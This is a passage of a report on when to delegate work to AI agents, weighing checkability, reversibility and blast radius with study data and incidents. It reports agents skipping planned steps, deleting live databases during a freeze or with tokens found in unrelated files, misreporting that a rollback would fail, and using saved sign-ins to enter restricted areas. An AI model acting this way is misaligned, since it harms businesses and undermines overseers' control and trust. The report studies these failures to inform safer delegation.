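There is some evidence that experts are better at recovering from errors. Among sessions that ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code in 19%, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The San Diego observations of developers are consistent with this, since those working within their expertise checked the agent's changes more closely.

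There is less reason to think experts are much better at choosing tasks. Fügener and colleagues cite earlier research in which training barely improved people's ability to judge what they knew, and METR's developers misjudged AI on projects they knew well. Good briefing and correction are therefore likelier explanations, but separating them would take an experiment, such as giving experts and novices the same tasks and swapping their instructions. Whatever the explanation, novices should not assume an agent will be as reliable for them as for an expert colleague.

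### When a judgement goes out of date

A person can judge an AI accurately and be wrong a few months later because the AI has changed. METR tracks this change with the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes half the time. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year.

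The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

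When AI improves quickly, people can end up delegating too little. Suppose an agent had a 20% chance of fixing the delivery-date bug last year and has a 90% chance now. At the lower stakes, delegating would have taken an average of 68 minutes last year, so the developer was right to spend an hour fixing the bug without the agent. Delegating would now take an average of 22 minutes, so a developer who still fixes such bugs without the agent wastes an average of 38 minutes on each one.

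An outdated rule of this kind can last a long time because people at work do not see how the AI would have done on a task they kept. Biswas and colleagues showed participants the AI's answer even in rounds where they had answered for themselves. At work, someone who gave up on AI after a few early failures gets no new evidence, while someone who delegates too much will at least see some of the resulting errors.

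Reports of rapid progress can also lead people to delegate too much. A time horizon of 27 hours means that the AI fails about half the time on tasks of that length, which is far too often for high-stakes work. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of the human completion times as those of a new hire or freelancer. An experienced employee who already knows the project might be much faster, and would gain less by delegating.

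Progress has also been uneven across tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the results useful. A developer who sees an agent excel at code with automatic tests may wrongly expect it to be as good at deciding what to research next. Management consultants made a similar mistake in a 2023 experiment when they relied on AI for a problem chosen to be beyond its abilities.

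Benchmark results may not carry over to a company's own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons projected from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google measured on internal work. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Even specialists struggle to keep their expectations current. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. By March a newer model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is closer to the original forecast, but it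 comes from a harder set of tasks, so the comparison is not exact.

Practitioners can instead test each new model on a few tasks from their own work, including some that earlier models failed. A small test is enough when the stakes are low. If an agent gets eight out of ten similar tasks right, its true success rate is probably between about 49% and 94%. That whole range is above the 32% needed to delegate the delivery-date bug at the lower stakes, but the 87% needed at the higher stakes falls within it, so the test doesn't show whether the agent is reliable enough for those.

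## Checkability: whether an error would be noticed

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time still gets one task in ten wrong, and the person who delegated the work has to find out which. How checkable the work is depends on the effort a check takes (C in the formula above) and the chance that it catches an error (d). A developer can confirm in a minute that the delivery page shows a plausible date. Working out the correct dates for several time zones and comparing them with the page takes longer but catches more errors.

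A check is worth making when

(1 − p) × d × (H − R) > C

The left side is the chance that the check catches an error, multiplied by the saving from catching it, which is the harm avoided (H) minus the repair time (R). At the lower stakes, the check of the delivery-date fix is only just worth doing, because it takes ten minutes and saves an average of 10.8.

People can easily overestimate the chance that an error will be noticed. An easy task may be hard to check. Anyone can copy out a thousand addresses, but finding one wrong digit means comparing them all. A test may not cover the error that matters. A competent person may lack the information to judge, as when an expert can't tell what a summary leaves out without seeing the original. And an error in a checkable result will still be missed if nobody checks it.

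### Results that are easier to verify than to produce

Computer scientists have studied the gap between solving a problem and checking a solution since at least 1971. That year, Stephen Cook formulated what became known as the P versus NP problem, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei applied to AI the idea that checking an answer can be easier or harder than producing it. A Sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, but checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei adds that people can make checking easier by preparing in advance, for example by writing an answer key or tests.

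According to Wei's "verifier's law," the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, because AI learns fastest when a computer can score many attempts quickly. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, considers verifiability the best predictor of what AI can learn to do well (quoted in Willison, 2025). If they are right, errors in tasks with checkable results are not only easier to notice but also tend to be less frequent.

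However, a task can look easier to check than it is. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can see whether the photographs load, but not whether the site is exposing private messages.

### How Microsoft's developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft. Thirteen developers had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 used agents daily.

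The developers oversaw agents by setting limits and instructions beforehand, agreeing on a plan with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched it work, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. They talked most about reviewing. They found it hard to understand code they had not written, and whenever the agent corrected something, they felt they had to review everything again.

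The practitioners used four shortcuts to review AI output faster. The interviews do not show how often these shortcuts miss errors, but other studies give some idea.

### Treating the plan as a record of the work

Several developers judged the agent's work largely by its plan. One looked at the plan and the outcome and did not care what the agent did in between. This works if the agent does everything in the plan and nothing important outside it, and the plan is detailed enough to expose a mistake. For example, a plan to fix the delivery-date bug might correctly include converting each date to the customer's time zone, but the code might still convert some dates twice.

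*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 attempts by agents to resolve reported software problems. The standard instructions told the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, fix it and validate the fix. Agents sometimes skipped or reordered these steps, and GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. In one run, an agent submitted a code change without testing it, and the problem remained. Anyone who took the instructions as a record of what the agent did would have believed that it had tested its fix.

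Reminding agents of the plan every five steps reduced such lapses. But the plans were generic instructions, not plans a developer had agreed with the agent for a particular task. The models were also small or are now old, so current agents may deviate less.

Evidence that does not come from the agent's own account is a better record. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) makes such evidence part of its definition of "verifiable". For the delivery-date bug, the developer could compare the stored dates before and after the change instead of reading the agent's summary.

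### Treating passing tests as proof

The Microsoft developers often looked at test results instead of reading the code. One argued that if the tests fully captured what the product's designers wanted, nobody would need to read the code. The tests would have to cover every behaviour that matters, expect the right results and run as intended.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audits 33 studies and describes ways that tests can miss errors. A test may run the changed code without checking what it produces. An agent that misunderstands a bug report may write a test based on the same misunderstanding, so the wrong code passes. In one older system, the program under repair took part in judging its own tests.

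Several research teams have measured how often code passes its tests but is still wrong. They used SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents write patches (changes to code) for real problems reported in open-source projects. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimated that 11% of the patches that passed were incorrect. Yu, Cao and colleagues (*SWE-ABS*, 2026) wrote stronger tests for about half of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a version people had screened for fairness. These tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from 30 leading agents, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

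The 20% figure is probably too high, because stronger tests can also reject good code. Yu and colleagues derived their tests from the official fixes, so a patch could fail for solving the problem in another way. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, rechecked 60 patches that had failed the stronger tests and relabelled eight as correct. In most of these cases, the test checked a detail that the problem report had not specified, such as the wording of a message. They ultimately considered 55 patches wrong, but for 32 of these the report may not have required what the failing test checked. Ordinary tests can also be too strict, which OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* attributes to developers writing them for one particular change and not as a general standard.

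Code can also solve the problem and still be unacceptable. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had already adopted, but even after METR adjusted for this inconsistency, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some AI patches broke other code or failed to solve the problem, while others were just badly written. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) similarly warns that code can pass every test and still violate a project's conventions. The agents in METR's study couldn't respond to feedback, and the newest model dated from 2025, so current agents working with a developer would probably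 do better.

These results do not mean that AI code is worse than human code. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) fed random input to programs written by agents and to standard human-written equivalents. The agents' programs failed less often but were more likely to hang.

A developer who reviews the tests instead of the code also has to recognise a wrong test. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers short functions with AI-written assertions, which are statements that should be true of a function's result. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

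Kaufman and colleagues give the example of a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given amount. The assertion for it ignored pairs of identical numbers, which are as close as numbers can be. Plain-English explanations gave no overall benefit, and poor ones made the programmers more confident than no explanation did.

### Skimming for problems

The Microsoft developers also skimmed the code, the agent's reasoning and its summary of changes. One glanced at the name and inputs of each new function to see whether it was needed. Another asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change. Skimming catches errors such as a missing file or an unnecessary function, but misses wrong logic in code with a sensible structure.

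In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice errors of this kind. Their 36 participants each did six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted error that the automatic checks missed. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions. In one task, code that added up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

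Participants fixed the error in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The table shows how far they got by checking for particular risks; they fixed two more errors in other ways.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Received code with a planted error | 71 |
| Made some check beyond the compulsory automatic ones | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
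| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed the error | 26 |

Most of the participants who failed had made some extra check, but it was often too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the error remained, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

An obvious failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 planted errors in tasks that came straight after an obvious failure, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this result is tentative. The overall success rate also depends on which errors were planted, since it ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes, so developers may check more carefully at work.

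Labelling code as AI-written may not make people read it more thoroughly. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, parts of which were labelled as AI-written. The practitioners spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled parts, but their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length, which suggests they read no more closely. The researchers did not measure whether the practitioners found the faults.

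Evidence from outside professional software development is mixed too. According to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), some studies found that checking data by eye worked, while others found that it made people overconfident in wrong results.

### Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory

Some developers trusted the agent when they knew too little to judge its work. One shipped a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier. They read every line and thought the code "looked legit", and the feature worked.

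A newcomer to Go who reads an agent's code cannot tell how many of its errors they would catch. For example, two parts of a program might change the same data at the same time, and the fault might appear only when many people use the feature. Trusting the agent makes sense if there is good reason to think it reliable in the unfamiliar field, or if something else would reveal a mistake, such as tests written by someone who knows the language.

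In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the planted errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these rates are rough. Less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident, and experience with AI agents made no clear difference to how many errors people fixed.

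One Microsoft developer gave the same request to two different agents and had more confidence when their answers agreed. If each agent is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 4% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human reviewers, but acknowledges that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of an AI author from the same model family.

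### Delegating the check to another AI

AI review is very cheap, but it can miss many errors. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches at three levels of effort. A review cost about nine cents on average with the largest model and half a cent with the smallest. Every combination of model and effort accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. In the 315 reviews of correct patches, the models rejected the patch 27 times.

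All the patches had already passed the benchmark's original tests, so those tests had missed the remaining errors. The models may also have done better than these figures show, because some patches labelled wrong may have been acceptable.

An AI reviewer also has to know what the code is supposed to do. For *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), researchers planted one bug in each of five functions, and Claude found all the textbook errors, such as a wrong rule for leap years. They then planted bugs that broke field-specific rules. One function scheduled aircraft maintenance only when both flying hours and flight cycles reached their limits, although either should have been enough. Detection rates for these bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the rule was. A developer who knows such a rule can state it in the request, but one working in an unfamiliar field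 may not know it exists.

Combining checks can catch far more errors. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), researchers planted 65 errors in scientific code, and their system, which combined AI review with other checks, stopped 64. When they compared eight models as reviewers, the models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 errors that reached them and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 sound changes. The three models that caught the most errors also rejected the most sound changes, although most of their objections named real weaknesses. Planted errors may be easier to spot than an agent's own, so the same checks might work less well in ordinary use.

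### When an imperfect check is good enough

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the four shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because agents produce more than anyone has time to examine. Some evidence suggests that people adjust their effort sensibly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites five experiments in which people engaged more with the task when checking was easier or the stakes were higher. One of the Microsoft developers let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another approved every line of code that belonged to a larger system.

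This is reasonable when errors do little harm. Suppose the developer's ten-minute check of the delivery-date fix catches 39% of errors, the rate in the Python experiment, instead of 90%. At the lower stakes, the expected time for delegation rises only from 28 to 34 minutes, so a better check is not worth more than six extra minutes. At the higher stakes, it rises from 86 to 383 minutes, whereas fixing the bug by hand would take an hour.

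The defence also depends on people knowing roughly how good their checks are. Someone who knows that skimming misses most errors can skim only when errors would do little harm. But participants who were highly confident in faulty code would have had no reason to check further, whatever the stakes. The defence is weaker still when somebody else bears the harm, as when a developer saves ten minutes and customers receive their orders late.

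A better check doesn't have to take much more effort. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before they began the other three. Participants made extra checks about as often as before, but fixed 51% of the planted errors, up from 28%. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but more of their checks addressed risks specific to the task, and they were better at recognising what the evidence showed. For the delivery-date bug, a task-specific check would be to place a test order just before midnight in the affected time zone, when a wrong conversion is most likely to change the day.

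## Reversibility and blast radius: how much damage an error could do

When an error gets past every check, the harm it does (H in the formula above) depends largely on reversibility and blast radius. Reversibility is how fully, quickly and cheaply someone can undo the effects of an action. Blast radius is how many systems, people or records an error could affect. It is easy to fold both into a single idea of "risk", but they vary independently:

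| | Small blast radius | Large blast radius |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Deleting a scratch file that the agent can recreate | Making a bad change to a shared setting that someone can roll back |
| **Hard to undo** | Deleting the only record of one customer | Publishing a company's source code |

A bad setting might take a website down for every customer, but someone who notices can restore the old value in a minute. Losing the only record of one customer affects nobody else, yet it may be permanent. Someone therefore needs to watch the website after the setting changes, and to make sure there is a copy of the record before the agent touches it.

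The two figures for harm in the delivery-date example, 120 and 3,000 minutes, could both apply to the same command. If the developer saves the old dates before the agent rewrites them, correcting the orders might take 120 minutes. Without a copy, the developer might need 3,000 minutes to reconstruct the dates from emails and invoices. If the copy is usable only nine times in ten, the expected harm is 408 minutes. Delegating then takes 34 minutes on average, compared with 28 with a perfect copy and 86 with none. Even an imperfect copy is well worth having, although the developer could still occasionally lose 50 hours.

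### Where the two ideas come from

Many managers and engineers know reversibility through Amazon's distinction between "one-way" and "two-way" doors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016), Bezos wrote to shareholders that large companies often err by making every decision the same way. He described one-way doors as decisions that are "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible". In a later letter, Amazon defined two-way doors as decisions that people can reverse with few or no consequences, and said that staff can make them quickly and locally.

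Both definitions combine reversibility with the size of the consequences, so they fit only two corners of the table. Deleting a scratch file is a two-way door, and publishing source code is a one-way door. The shared setting is harder to classify because it is easy to change back but may have serious consequences in the meantime.

"Blast radius" originally meant the distance within which an explosion does damage. Software engineers use it for how far a fault spreads. In chaos engineering, for example, they deliberately cause faults in a running system to find its weaknesses. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* makes engineers responsible for containing the effects, since these experiments can hurt customers. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares a system divided into isolated parts to a ship with watertight compartments, where a breach floods only one compartment.

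### When someone can really undo an action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were:

- Somebody has a full record of the earlier state.
- The person or agent doing the restoring already has the access to put it back, without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An action can meet some of these conditions and fail others. A developer may be able to see in a log exactly which delivery dates an agent changed, but not have permission to restore the old ones. If the shop's software has already emailed the new dates to customers, restoring the database does not recall the emails. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, therefore has a separate category for actions where the system can restore the agent's own state but the effect may already have reached the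 outside world.

Some actions can be compensated for but not undone. A company can replace a leaked password to stop further use, but it cannot take back what somebody has already copied. A refund returns a customer's money but not the time they spent complaining.

People usually have to prepare for an undo before the agent acts. Deleting a database, for example, also destroys the information needed to rebuild it. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, therefore builds each tool in three parts. The first saves what an undo would need, the second carries out the action, and the third can reverse it. External emails and payments cannot be reversed, so the system holds them until other agents whose work might still force an undo have finished.

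Restoring even a good copy can cause damage if people do it carelessly. Waghmare and Sufi tested several ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file after somebody else had edited the file too. Restoring the whole saved file wiped out the other person's work. Merging the versions preserved that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. Similarly, restoring last night's copy of the entire database to recover the delivery dates would also remove every order customers had placed since.

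An action may also be reversible only for a limited time. A cloud provider might keep deleted data for 48 hours, which is long enough if the deletion takes down a website immediately, but little help if the only symptom is that some parcels arrive on the wrong day the next week. Reversibility therefore depends partly on checkability, because someone has to notice the error while it can still be undone.

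These complications make reversibility hard to judge in the abstract. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools that agents can use, and Sufi then reviewed a sample. Of the 148 tools Sufi rated, 75 received the same rating as in the draft and 67 received a less reversible one. The ratings differed partly because of different assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could reverse it. AI proposed most of Sufi's ratings, so the comparison doesn't properly test whether independent experts agree. It does suggest that whether an action can be undone is unclear until somebody specifies who would undo it, with what access and how soon.

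### What a task needs and what an agent can reach

The blast radius of an error depends on what the agent's credentials allow it to do, which is often much more than the task requires. For example, an agent correcting delivery dates in a database needs access to only one column of one table. If it runs with the developer's own credentials, it may also be able to delete the customer list, change the website and send emails in the company's name.

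*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off their AI agents' approval requests because the interruptions slowed them down. Their computers also held credentials for the live databases. Two of the agents deleted tables from live systems while fixing bugs. The company did not treat the deletions as security incidents, because both were temporary tables that a developer had just created and the developers had authorised the work. But the same access would have allowed an agent to delete an important table.

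Agents sometimes use access that a person left available but did not deliberately give them. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents as offline simulations and ran current AI models on them. Each simulation had a control version that removed only the suspected cause. One simulation was based on an incident in which an OpenAI agent accessed Australian government health portals. In that simulation, agents used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, but they never entered it in 30 control sessions.

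The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, most of them at Microsoft, tried to limit damage in several ways, though some just used the default settings. One kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete, and another experimented with agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes cannot affect other systems. Others split work into small tasks to keep changes within a few files. Small tasks make the intended change easier to review, but they do not narrow the agent's access, so an agent that goes wrong on a ten-line fix can still delete a database if its credentials allow it.

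### How small reversible steps add up

Checking that each action can be undone doesn't rule out lasting harm. Correcting one wrong date by hand might take a minute, but an agent can change 10,000 dates before anyone looks, and correcting those would take about 167 hours. Small chances that an undo will fail also add up. If 50 changes each have an independent 99% chance of reversing cleanly, the chance that all 50 do is only about 60%.

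*POLAR* (2026) describes a system that tries to assess how reversible a whole sequence of actions is. It searches for steps that would reverse the sequence and adds up what would be lost in the process. An action with outside effects that nobody can reverse counts as entirely unrecoverable, even if the other actions are easy to undo.

Steps that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. Reading a customer file changes nothing, and sending a message to an outside service may be routine, but an agent that does one after the other may disclose the file. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore puts any action that could send data out into its least reversible class once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list.

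### How often agents take irreversible actions

The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, which are actions that agents take through tools, from the service that other companies use to build products on Claude. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% seemed to involve a human in some way.

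Claude made all these classifications from the context of each call. It also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that nothing would happen if the action went wrong, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, while high autonomy meant that it was operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores:

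| What the agents were doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Anthropic regards the scores as useful for comparing actions, not as precise measurements. A higher score does not mean an action is harder to reverse. Bug fixes scored higher than meeting reminders, even though a team can usually roll back a fix and nobody can unsend a reminder. The reminders scored low because a mistaken one does little harm, whereas a bad fix may affect every user of the application.

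Even if only 0.8% of calls are irreversible, a long task may well include one. At that rate, a task that took 100 calls would include 0.8 irreversible ones on average. The number must vary a great deal between tasks, because an agent that answers customers' emails takes irreversible actions all day while one that edits code may take none. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where agents make long runs of small edits that people can easily reverse. In Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings, by contrast, 21% of the available tools fell into the least reversible class. The two studies used different tools and definitions, but the figures are compatible if agents have many irreversible actions available and seldom use them.

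Claude also judged each call in isolation, so it could not see how several calls combined and could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. It could not reliably tell what happened outside the conversation either, such as whether a storage company keeps a copy of data that a command deletes. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share of calls with a human involved is probably below 73%. The separate percentages do not show how many of the irreversible actions had a safeguard.

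### Whether people hold back the riskier operations

The experiment by Dizon and colleagues, which let students use a web application themselves or ask an AI assistant, gives some indication of whether people keep dangerous actions for themselves. The students did not clearly use the assistant less for deletions. They sent it about as many messages per deletion as per read-only task, and slightly fewer per task that created something.

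The researchers treated reading and creating as low-risk, and updating and deleting as high-risk. This division roughly tracks reversibility but not blast radius. One "create" task was to add a user with an assigned role, and in a real system the wrong role could expose all the data that role can access, while one "delete" task removed a single post. Students who considered consequences rather than the type of operation might well have shown the same pattern.

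Dizon and colleagues nevertheless recommend that designers not count on users to hold back. They suggest building confirmation steps, previews and reversible operations into the agent's route, with protection at least as strong as in the ordinary interface. This is sensible even though the result on risk was inconclusive, because the agent's route had weaker protection in at least one real case.

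### What went wrong in three deletions

Reports of agents destroying data need checking before anyone draws lessons from them. Wang and colleagues compared 253 incident records with more detailed sources and had to correct 76. Two more conflicted with their sources. In one of these, a headline said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation blamed human error, so the case offers no lesson about judging what an agent can access or whether its actions can be reversed.

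The best-known case is from July 2025, when the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building software. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes to live systems. Lemkin had also told the agent many times to change nothing without permission. The agent wrongly reported that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin later recovered the data.

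The misjudgement was about access, because the freeze was only an instruction and the agent still had credentials to change the live database. In Wang and colleagues' simulation of the incident, the agent had to fix a bug in a project whose automatic tests used the live database. Agents wiped live data in about half the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database, the data survived in all 15 sessions. The simulation shows that running tests on the live database can cause such a loss, but the researchers could not see Replit's logs, so they could not establish exactly what happened to Lemkin's database.

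Access and reversibility both failed at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates it to April 24, 2026, and the founder, Crane, gives an account of it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

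Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could delete data. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab countered that narrower tokens existed, but acknowledged that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. On either account, a token meant for managing domains could destroy the business's main database.

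Crane also published a message in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. If that is true, the agent misjudged the blast radius. But the agent wrote this explanation after the deletion, and it may not describe what led to the action.

The deletion was harder to reverse than people might have expected. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions through its API, the interface that software uses, took effect immediately. A Railway employee explained this difference in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) to a customer who had lost a volume through the API on April 13. The agent also deleted PocketOS's backups, which were in the same volume, and the company's most recent other copy was three months old.

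Railway eventually restored the data from its off-site disaster backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete, but it came too late to prevent disruption that weekend. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

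Railway (2026) has since given deletions through the API the same 48-hour delay, but this protects against only one kind of deletion. Another customer accidentally deleted data from inside a database and asked for the same recovery in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Railway replied that the cases were very different because the copy that saved PocketOS was a safeguard against losing a whole volume.

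A third deletion happened at DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that a Claude Code agent deleted the live database while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. The agent used Terraform, which can build or remove a whole set of cloud systems with one command. AWS restored the data within 24 hours, after the owner, Grigorev, paid for faster support.

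Access was again the main failure, since a clean-up of duplicates could reach the live database. But Grigorev's remedies mostly improved reversibility. They included more backups in more places, daily tests that the backups could be restored, and protection against deletion, but no changes to the agent. The daily tests matter because an untested backup may not work when someone needs it.

Three well-publicised cases cannot show how common such failures are. Larger collections have the same problem because people file reports when an agent breaks something. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found data loss in 31% of 547 incidents involving coding assistants, but that is not the rate at which assistants lose data in ordinary use. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which holds 487 records, attributes agent failures to a model's behaviour combined with its credentials, its tools and the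 authority people give it.

The simulations are better evidence about causes. Across all the simulations, the five models Wang and colleagues tested repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% when the suspected cause was absent. Of the 72 incidents they collected that did real harm, 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agents were doing what the task required and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test that used live data.

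Repeating a rule to the agents did not prevent most of the harm, which suggests that a firmer instruction would not have helped Lemkin much. Harm fell for all five models, and to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, when a warning named the specific hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests would delete the live database. But someone has to know about the hazard to write the warning, and Crane did not know what the token could do. Wang and colleagues also advise keeping credentials for live systems out of an agent's reach, which works even against hazards nobody has thought of.

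## How clinicians decide what to hand to AI

Clinicians weigh much the same things as developers, but their mistakes can injure people. A doctor cannot take back a wrong dose once the patient has swallowed it, and the doctor who signed the prescription may have to answer for it personally.

Clinicians mostly delegate drafting to AI. A drafted note or message has no effect until someone signs or sends it, so a person still takes the step that is hard to undo. Safety then depends on how well that person reviews the draft first.

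### What clinicians hand over and what they keep

In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, Kim, An and colleagues (2026) analysed written answers that 311 Korean psychiatrists gave in late 2025. The psychiatrists described using AI to summarise records, prepare educational materials for patients, compare medicines and check drug interactions. These tasks are structured and fairly easy to review. Respondents generally accepted AI as an aid, but not as a therapist, diagnostic authority or crisis responder.

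One reason was that AI may not get the information it needs. A respondent described a patient who lost trust in their psychiatrist after ChatGPT gave a different diagnosis. The psychiatrist was right, and the patient had told ChatGPT only about the symptoms they acknowledged. Developers also keep tasks when an agent lacks context, but can usually supply it if they take the time. A patient may not know what they have left out, though a psychiatrist may notice it from how the patient speaks or behaves. Other respondents thought therapy depended on a human relationship, which better information would not provide.

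In a smaller survey, published as *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Care*, Alsalman (2026) asked 100 psychiatrists and family doctors in Saudi Arabia whether future AI could fully replace clinicians in ten psychiatric tasks. For documentation, 79% thought this likely, compared with 24% for empathetic care and between 8% and 30% for detecting suicidal or homicidal thoughts. The question was about what AI could do, so the answers don't show what these doctors would hand over. For example, a doctor might believe AI can detect suicidal thoughts and still insist on asking the patient in person.

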